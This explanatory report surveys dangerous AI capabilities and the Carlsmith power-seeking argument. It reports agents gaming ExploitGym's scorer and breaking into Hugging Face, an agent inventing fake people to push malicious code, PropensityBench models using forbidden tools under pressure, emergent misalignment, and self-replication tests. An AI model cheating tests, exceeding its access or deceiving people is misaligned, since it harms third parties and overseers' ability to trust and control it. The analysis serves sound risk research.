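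The laboratory trial is also becoming outdated. Its participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and the best public model has since gained 24 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well over a year's progress at the recent rate. Newer tests have not replaced the trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developer, Reflection, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Experts can score such plans, but nobody tried them in a laboratory, and the sample was too small for statistical significance. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

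Companies deliberately train models on biology because medical researchers want the help, so only the use for weapons is unplanned. An attacker would still have to obtain the materials and equipment that the trial provided, combine the separate tasks into one project, and then produce and spread the result. Someone with biological training would find much of this easier than a novice would and could better judge the model's advice, so trials on novices may leave out the people whom AI would help most.

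### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

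| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

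AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

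An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of making a model more persuasive, with 76,977 people and 707 political issues.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
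| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from a determined group. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four leading models from late 2025.

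AI models' persuasiveness is partly unplanned. In the 2025 study, bigger models were more persuasive even though all had the same training for ordinary conversation. The newer GPT-4o gained its 3.5 points from changes in later training, and it also made more false claims. OpenAI may have made those changes only to build a better chatbot. But anyone who wants a more persuasive model can train for that directly.

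The effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month. If opinions kept returning at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months (0.4^10 is about 0.01%). In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

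Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI may therefore be more useful for mobilising a movement's supporters than for converting its opponents.

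Reaching enough voters is the biggest remaining obstacle, because the researchers paid people to take part and most voters will not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. If a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and 2% of those vote differently as a result, it changes one vote in a thousand. That is enough to decide only a very close election, and the other side can use AI too. Persuading a few people in important positions could do more damage. For example, an agent might convince an engineer to hand over a password or an auditor to overlook a fault. The experiments tested persuasion on policy opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether this would work.

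### Self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and pay for them would be very hard to shut down. Testing this ability in full would be reckless, so the AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests its parts separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test whether an agent can obtain money and computing power, copy a model's parameters out of a secured system, get the copy running elsewhere, and keep it running.

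Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in the original test. In 15 of the 20 task groups, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. This is a generous standard, because an agent with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it. The model could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

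The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Those results predate all 2026 models, including Claude Mythos Preview, so the best current agents would probably do better.

An agent with an average score of 60% could succeed at replicating much less than 60% of the time. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, it would complete all of them 13% of the time. If it could never pass an identity check and had no way around one, it would always fail. But a human accomplice could pass the check for it, so a missing skill offers less protection against misuse than against an agent acting alone.

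The size of the best models is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, which gives the company time to notice. The copy would then need several expensive chips, which somebody would have to pay for every day. An agent running on an open-weight model avoids the first of these difficulties because it can download another copy.

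Self-replication has no obvious commercial use, but the skills it requires do. Companies train coding agents to rent servers, install software and keep it running, and an agent that is good at all of this needs little more to install a copy of itself. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists self-replication among the major risks highlighted by its tests of 22 models. The benchmark ranks models by how safely they respond, including when someone tries to get round their safeguards, so it is better evidence of how models tend to behave than of whether they could replicate themselves.

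The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI can already get into another company's systems without permission. Copying a model there and keeping it running while people try to remove it would be much harder.

### AI research

Developers openly want AI to do AI research. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This figure doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does, because staff choose which tasks to hand over, decide what to study, check the results and deal with the failures. Agents are still weak at this kind of judgement, as Epoch AI found when it tried them on its own work.

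The remaining human work limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times faster, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table shows the result when AI works ten times faster than people.

| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

If AI can do only 50% of the work, even infinitely fast AI would at most double the overall speed. Raising that share to 90% therefore matters much more than making AI faster at the half it can already do.

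A codebreaking project at Anthropic shows the same limit. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a weakened cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If the model had taken one day, the project would have been only about a sixth shorter. Automatic checking would have saved far more time, and it is possible for some research, such as making a program run faster.

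AI systems that can do AI research could speed up every other dangerous capability, because they all depend on better models. If research went twice as fast, a gain that now takes a year would take six months, but governments and hospitals would not necessarily prepare twice as fast. Biology would speed up less than hacking and mathematics, because it requires laboratory work, while models can practise the other two on a computer.

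Progress could also speed up, since a better model can do more of the research that produces the next one. Whether it does depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and makes researchers 30% faster. If the next improvement requires 10% more work, it takes about 10 months. If it requires 50% more work, it takes about 14 months, and progress slows despite the help from AI. Recent progress has accelerated by several measures, but companies have also been spending more on computing power, so the acceleration alone does not show how much AI contributed.

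This capability is dangerous only indirectly, if it produces models with other dangerous skills faster than people can test them and prepare. Judgement and checking limit it, and so does the supply of computing power, because an agent with many good ideas still has to wait for chips to try them on.

### Codebreaking

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. Hackers usually look for mistakes in the programs that use encryption rather than attack the mathematics. In 2026, Claude models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics itself.

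One of these was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK's designers intended it to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption. It was a candidate for a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure of HAWK that makes HAWK easier to attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

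Larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to attack, but their keys would have had to double in size to restore the original level of security, and small keys had been one of HAWK's attractions. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). This is unusually strong evidence of a new capability, because the model produced a working demonstration and the designers, who had the most reason to doubt the result, accepted it. The weakness did not endanger anyone, since no system used HAWK.

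The project on a weakened cipher is more revealing about testing. The cipher was a version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, with seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. Mythos Preview made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still far from practical. In the early runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find. It looked for new ideas only after the researcher wrote that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. A tester who stopped after the early runs would have missed this ability.

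On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers reporting an unreleased Claude model's results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard that NIST based two of its standards on them: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The main result is a new quantum method for attacking such problems.

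The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards", according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the method could beat earlier ones on much larger lattice problems. At the sizes the standards use, it would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical.

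A method that is faster in theory can be slower in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Problem size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^154 steps | 2^729 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^1,229 steps | 2^1,728 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^2,458 steps | 2^2,197 steps |

The new attack eventually outperforms the other, but only on problems that neither could ever finish. Anthropic's actual method is similarly far from practical use. Independent researchers told NPR that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The observable universe does not contain enough atoms to build one. On 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster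 phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

Some results may not have been published. Biometric Update also reports that US security agencies said on 2 December that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. AFP's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". These statements suggest that well-informed people take the possibility of a practical attack seriously, but do not show that anyone has one.

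Anthropic attributes its July results to the same abilities that have let models solve research problems in mathematics. Codebreaking therefore looks largely like a by-product of those abilities, although the company did not say whether it had also trained the model on codebreaking. It did deliberately set the model to look for attacks. Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers just a year earlier.

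To cause extreme harm, an attacker would need a practical way to break encryption that people use, and would need it before that encryption is replaced. Replacement is slow, and MeriTalk reports that US government agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to convert the rest. Replacing the encryption also does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, which the attacker can read once a method exists.

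### The five capabilities compared

| Capability | Strength of evidence | Did developers plan it? | Main obstacles to extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strong for written and computer-based tasks; weak and dated for laboratory work | Biology in general, yes; help with weapons, no | Materials, equipment, practical skill and slow feedback |
| Persuasion | Strong for short text conversations; weak for high-stakes decisions | Partly; it grows with size, but developers can also train for it | Reaching enough people, or the right ones, and effects that fade |
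| Self-replication | Moderate, from tests of separate parts in 2025 | The parts, mostly yes; the whole, no | Identity checks, money, hardware and people trying to shut it down |
| AI research | Moderate, from company records and outside tests | Yes | Poor judgement, human checking and limited computing power; the harm is indirect |
| Codebreaking | Strong for HAWK; theoretical for the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Probably a by-product of mathematical skill, with the role of special training unknown | No publicly known practical attack on the current standards |

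## What turns a dangerous capability into harm?

A dangerous capability causes harm when a person or an agent uses it, the safeguards fail, and the target can neither withstand the attack nor recover quickly. In July 2026, agents in two sets of hacking tests attacked real organisations and people without being asked to. The damage was small. In the larger attack, this was mainly because the agents were looking for information and had no reason to destroy anything.

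### Two routes from capability to harm

Both misuse and misalignment require more than capability, but they require different things.

| Condition | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A person obtains a capable model | The agent has tools or connections that let it reach the target |
| Reason for using the capability | The person intends harm | The agent has a propensity to pursue harmful aims or use harmful means |
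| Failed safeguards | Refusals, filters, account checks or restrictions on who can use the model | Isolation, monitoring or human approval of the agent's actions |
| Vulnerable world | The target lacks good defences, backups or emergency plans | The same |

Harm from misuse depends on how many people want to cause great harm and can obtain a suitable model, while harm from misalignment depends more on how often agents run. If an agent did something seriously harmful once in a million runs, a company that ran it ten million times should expect about ten such events.

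Greater capability can also weaken the other barriers. An agent that is better at hacking is better at escaping a closed test environment and evading the software that monitors it. Releasing an open-weight model removes both the access barrier to misuse and most of the developer's safeguards against it.

### Marginal risk as a ladder

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares marginal risk to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Its height represents how hard the harm is to cause, which may have little to do with how severe it would be. The rungs are whatever the attacker needs, such as knowledge, money, materials and staff. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI supplies some of the missing ones.

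Someone who wants to make and release a dangerous virus needs a workable protocol, the right materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread it. AI currently helps most with the protocol. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of novices could do this without AI, about 34% could with it.

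The table applies the same odds ratio to a trained biologist, although the study did not test experts. The other figures are invented, and AI is assumed to help only with the protocol.

| Stage | Novice's chance | Trained biologist's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol without AI | 10% | 70% |
| Writing the protocol with AI | 34% | 92% |
| Obtaining the materials | 5% | 50% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 5% | 50% |
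| Spreading the virus | 20% | 20% |
| **All stages without AI** | 0.005% | 3.5% |
| **All stages with AI** | 0.017% | 4.6% |

AI more than triples the novice's chance of success, but the increase is only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The biologist's chance rises by less than a third, which adds more than one percentage point. Novices would account for most of the added risk only if about 90 of them made an attempt for every biologist who did.

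The example also shows why it helps to make the steps that AI cannot supply harder to complete. If companies that make DNA screened their orders and this halved the biologist's chance of obtaining the materials, the overall chance would fall to 2.3%, lower than it was without AI. The US government published a framework for such screening in 2023, but CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished in 2026.

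The missing steps between capability and harm are different in other fields. AI cannot give anyone enriched uranium, so it barely helps an ordinary person get a nuclear weapon, though it might help a state that already has nuclear scientists and facilities. In hacking, an agent can carry out most of the steps by itself. AI also helps defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

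One problem with marginal risk is that it depends on the baseline. If five companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can correctly say it added little risk, even though the total risk has grown a lot. Using a fixed baseline avoids this problem, as OpenAI does when it compares its models with the tools of about 2021.

### Harmful tendencies can also arise unplanned

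Developers do not choose all of a model's tendencies, just as they do not choose all of its skills. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

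Training on secure code did not have this effect, so extra practice at programming was not the cause. Training on insecure code did not have it either when the examples presented the code as educational, so the flaws alone cannot explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the models learned to imitate a malicious assistant when the examples showed one giving flawed code to unsuspecting users, but not when the code was meant for teaching.

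These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. But a developer might do something similar without realising it, for instance by rewarding answers that exploit flaws in an automatic check.

*PropensityBench* tests how agents behave when they cannot complete a task safely. The agent has two tools and is told that both can do the job. One is safe, and the agent is told not to use the other because of the damage it would cause, which is explained. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that makes clear the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent still avoids the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior staff about, for example, a deadline, financial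 losses or a plan to replace the agent. The tools are simulated, so they cause no real harm.

The researchers ran 12 models through 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure. The table shows how often four of the models used the harmful tool.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the highest pressure | By the highest pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
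| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When asked directly, the models identified the harmful tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases, yet some still used it. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name increased its use, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same. Some models therefore seem to respond more to alarming words than to the harm itself. General ability had almost no correlation with how often a model used the harmful tool, so more capable models were not reliably safer.

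These percentages probably overstate how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work, where the safe method usually succeeds. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that reaches the highest pressure level has had up to 156 turns in which to misbehave, compared with 12 before the pressure starts. Repeated failure of the safe method might therefore explain part of the increase, even without the urgent messages.

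A safe method that never works may seem contrived, but OpenAI accidentally put its own agents in much the same position in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where an agent must build a working attack that exploits a given software flaw. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

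Many of the tasks may have been impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents and set up a message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

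The agents' main goal was to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not running this check, so the cheat could have worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 aimed to get the scorer's code, information about the scorer, or direct access to it. Many also aimed to find solutions or records of earlier attempts.

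Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). METR found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered doing so.

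Less than 13 hours after first running code inside Hugging Face, the agents had administrator-level access to some of its systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about suspicious activity in its research systems.

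OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In May, a team there had noticed agents using an improvised message board. After a security alert in late June, the staff on call decided the tests did not need to stop. OpenAI paused them after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to access the original and copy it, and the automatic scorer rewarded the perfect match. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI had deliberately trained agents to persist and collaborate, but had not planned for them to tend to use these skills to break into systems.

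METR's findings about motives are less certain than its evidence that the attack took place. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the enormous records. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the classifying, had taken part in the attack.

### Fake identities in the AI Security Institute's tests

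Later in July, agents also went beyond their task when the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

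To solve a hacking challenge, that agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run harmful code.

The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and the outcome depended on people being careful.

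Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, though their instructions did not forbid it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but it only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. That makes it harder to judge how prone they are to such actions, but the danger to the maintainer was real whatever they believed.

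### How worrying were these incidents?

The dangerous tools in PropensityBench were simulated, but in July agents used real hacking skills against a real company without being asked. One of METR's fellow investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might be the last such warning.

The testers had switched off many safeguards, which is the strongest reason not to generalise too far. Both OpenAI and AISI had disabled filters against hacking so they could measure the models' capabilities. AISI had also deliberately given its agents open internet access. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task.

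Most agents joined an attack that others had started, so a hundredfold reduction might not have cut the number of attackers from 700 to about seven, as it would have if each agent had decided independently. With the safeguards on, there might have been no attack, or one agent might still have found a way in and told the others. METR did not assess the safeguards, so the evidence for the reduction comes only from OpenAI.

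These safeguards are more reassuring for customers than for developers, who have to remove some of them to find out what a new model can do before release. Testing a dangerous capability can therefore give the model a chance to use it. Better isolation and live monitoring would reduce this risk without making the test less informative.

The agents' narrow goal also limited the damage. They became less interested in Hugging Face when they found little there that would help them trick the scorer, although many runs also ended at about that time. One agent had a credential that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's servers, but it chose not to because of the ethical risk. Yet the same goal was enough to start the attack. An agent with no interest in power or destruction can still do serious harm while trying to pass a test.

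### What extreme harm would have required

Even destroying all of Hugging Face's data would probably have caused far less harm than tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares the July incidents with an attack that could cause harm on that scale.

| Factor | July 2026 | An attack causing extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mainly an AI platform and an open-source project | Power, water, hospitals, or software on which many of them depend |
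| Aim | Higher scores or a solved challenge | Destruction, or a goal that makes destruction useful or acceptable |
| Reach | A few organisations | Many organisations at about the same time |
| Duration | About two days inside Hugging Face | Long enough to defeat attempts to remove the attacker and repair the damage |
| Response | Hugging Face cut off access, and people rejected malicious code | Defences, backups and emergency services fail |

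The AISI incident shows how an attack could reach many organisations at once. If a maintainer approves malicious code in a widely used project, everyone who installs the next version may receive it. Duration is probably the hardest condition for a misaligned agent to meet, because its developer can turn it off. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July. To keep running after such a shutdown, the model would need to be running somewhere outside OpenAI's control. In tests so far, agents have completed only some of the steps this requires.

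A malicious person could supply the destructive aim that was missing in July. A criminal group or hostile government could direct agents at hospitals, and the model would need no harmful propensity beyond a willingness to follow instructions. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately. Attackers would first need a capable enough model without effective safeguards, which they might steal or find among open-weight models.

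Even then, the attackers would usually need to succeed many times, since a single attack like the one on the power grid would fall well short of extreme harm. The July agents showed that hundreds of copies can divide the work of an attack, but they attacked mainly one company and sometimes got in each other's way.

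## How does this concern fit the wider argument for AI catastrophe?

Unplanned dangerous capabilities make it more likely that a company will build and use a system before anyone knows it can cause extreme harm. The best-known argument for an AI catastrophe also requires such systems to seek power and people to fail to stop them, and neither follows from the capabilities alone. Catastrophic misuse does not require the AI to seek power.

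### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research.

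Each estimate in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole chain.

| Premise | Original estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
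| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

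The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies sell agents that plan and act, and AI has beaten elite debaters at persuasion. It is debatable whether any current system has all three properties, but even setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the overall estimate only to 9.9%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about premises 3 to 5.

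Multiplying a long list of estimates tends to give too low an answer, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. Carlsmith checked for this by condensing the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also treats his figure as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false.

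Premise 4 describes an extreme risk, since its $1 trillion in damage exceeds the hundreds of billions of dollars that Shevlane and colleagues require. Carlsmith's original estimates made damage on that scale more than two and a half times as likely as existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects premise 5 entirely could still think that misaligned AI poses an extreme risk.

### Why many goals could make power useful

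A misaligned system does not necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, during certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of them. This could do serious harm, but engineers can fix it. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when the engineers tried to take back control.

An AI agent may seek power because power helps with almost any goal. An agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task, and one with more money, computing power or access can finish more kinds of task. Carlsmith's instrumental convergence hypothesis is that a misaligned agent that can plan and understand power will tend to seek it by default, even if it does not value power for its own sake.

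Suppose an agent can bring about two of ten possible outcomes with its own account on a company network, but needs an administrator's password for the other eight. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is an 80% chance that the password would help it achieve that goal.

Developers do not pick an agent's goals at random. They train against the power-seeking they notice, which could give the agent a habit of never considering plans to seek power. Carlsmith accepts that this might work but thinks it would be delicate to achieve, because the agent would have to understand how useful power is and consistently ignore it. He presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what agents will do, so evidence could count against it.

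One early experiment offers some evidence for this. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or seeking. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Neither team was rewarded for controlling objects. However, blocks and ramps were almost the only useful things in that world, and the researchers were not trying to discourage the agents from taking them.

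The attack on Hugging Face is more realistic evidence, because the agents' main goal was to find out how a test scored them, and that goal gave them a reason to seek control of another company's systems.

### What unplanned capabilities add

Carlsmith's first premise becomes more plausible if ordinary training can produce dangerous skills, because no company then has to build them in deliberately. He also gives some weight to the possibility that planning and strategic awareness will emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separately lists a related precondition, that some systems know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Shevlane and colleagues include this capability, situational awareness, in their list of dangerous capabilities.

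Unnoticed capabilities matter most to premise 4, since a developer who underestimates a system will use it more freely. Suppose a company holds back 80% of the dangerous systems it recognises and releases the other 20%, along with all the ones it misses. If its tests catch 70% of dangerous systems, it releases 44% of them (14% knowingly and 30% unknowingly). If its tests catch 95%, it releases 24%. In this invented example, better tests nearly halve the number of dangerous systems in use without making any system better behaved.

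Having dangerous capabilities does not show that an AI system would seek power, because a system can be able to cause harm without being inclined to. In the PropensityBench experiments, a model's general ability had almost no correlation with how often it used a forbidden tool.

People may also be able to correct the problem even if an AI agent develops a dangerous capability. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and provoke a response. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and a frightening enough incident could lead to bans that nobody would consider today. He points out that nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that societies have largely avoided human cloning.

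He also gives reasons why correction could fail. AI systems might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures. Safe systems might cost more or perform worse, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. And a misaligned agent with long-term goals might behave well for years, until it had a good chance of succeeding. That last possibility depends on capabilities, because the agent must be good at deception to hide its goals from people who are looking for signs of misalignment.

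### Misuse does not need power-seeking

If every AI system did exactly what its user wanted, premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument would be false and the argument would fail. But a terrorist could still ask a capable model for help with a virus, and a hostile government could still use agents to attack a power grid.

Carlsmith leaves this possibility out of his estimate, and also the possibility that AI gives some people too much power over others. Misuse could therefore add to the total risk. But few attacks would meet the standard of premise 5, since even a disaster that killed millions would usually leave the survivors in charge of their future. The most likely exceptions are a pandemic severe enough to prevent recovery, and a small group that used AI to seize power and never lost it.

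### Does the argument need sudden jumps?

Carlsmith does not think the argument requires a sudden leap in AI ability, though he notes that people sometimes treat one as essential. Slower progress gives people more time to learn from failures, but the failures can keep getting worse if nobody solves the underlying problem.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, is more optimistic about gradual progress. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), he describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her little brother to mislead him, in a whisper so loud that Ng heard it. He thinks AI will learn to deceive in the same clumsy, visible stages. He relies partly on the "mirage" result, which found that many apparent jumps in capability came from all-or-nothing scoring. He is confident that developers will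 have plenty of time to spot problems as long as they keep testing and monitoring their systems.

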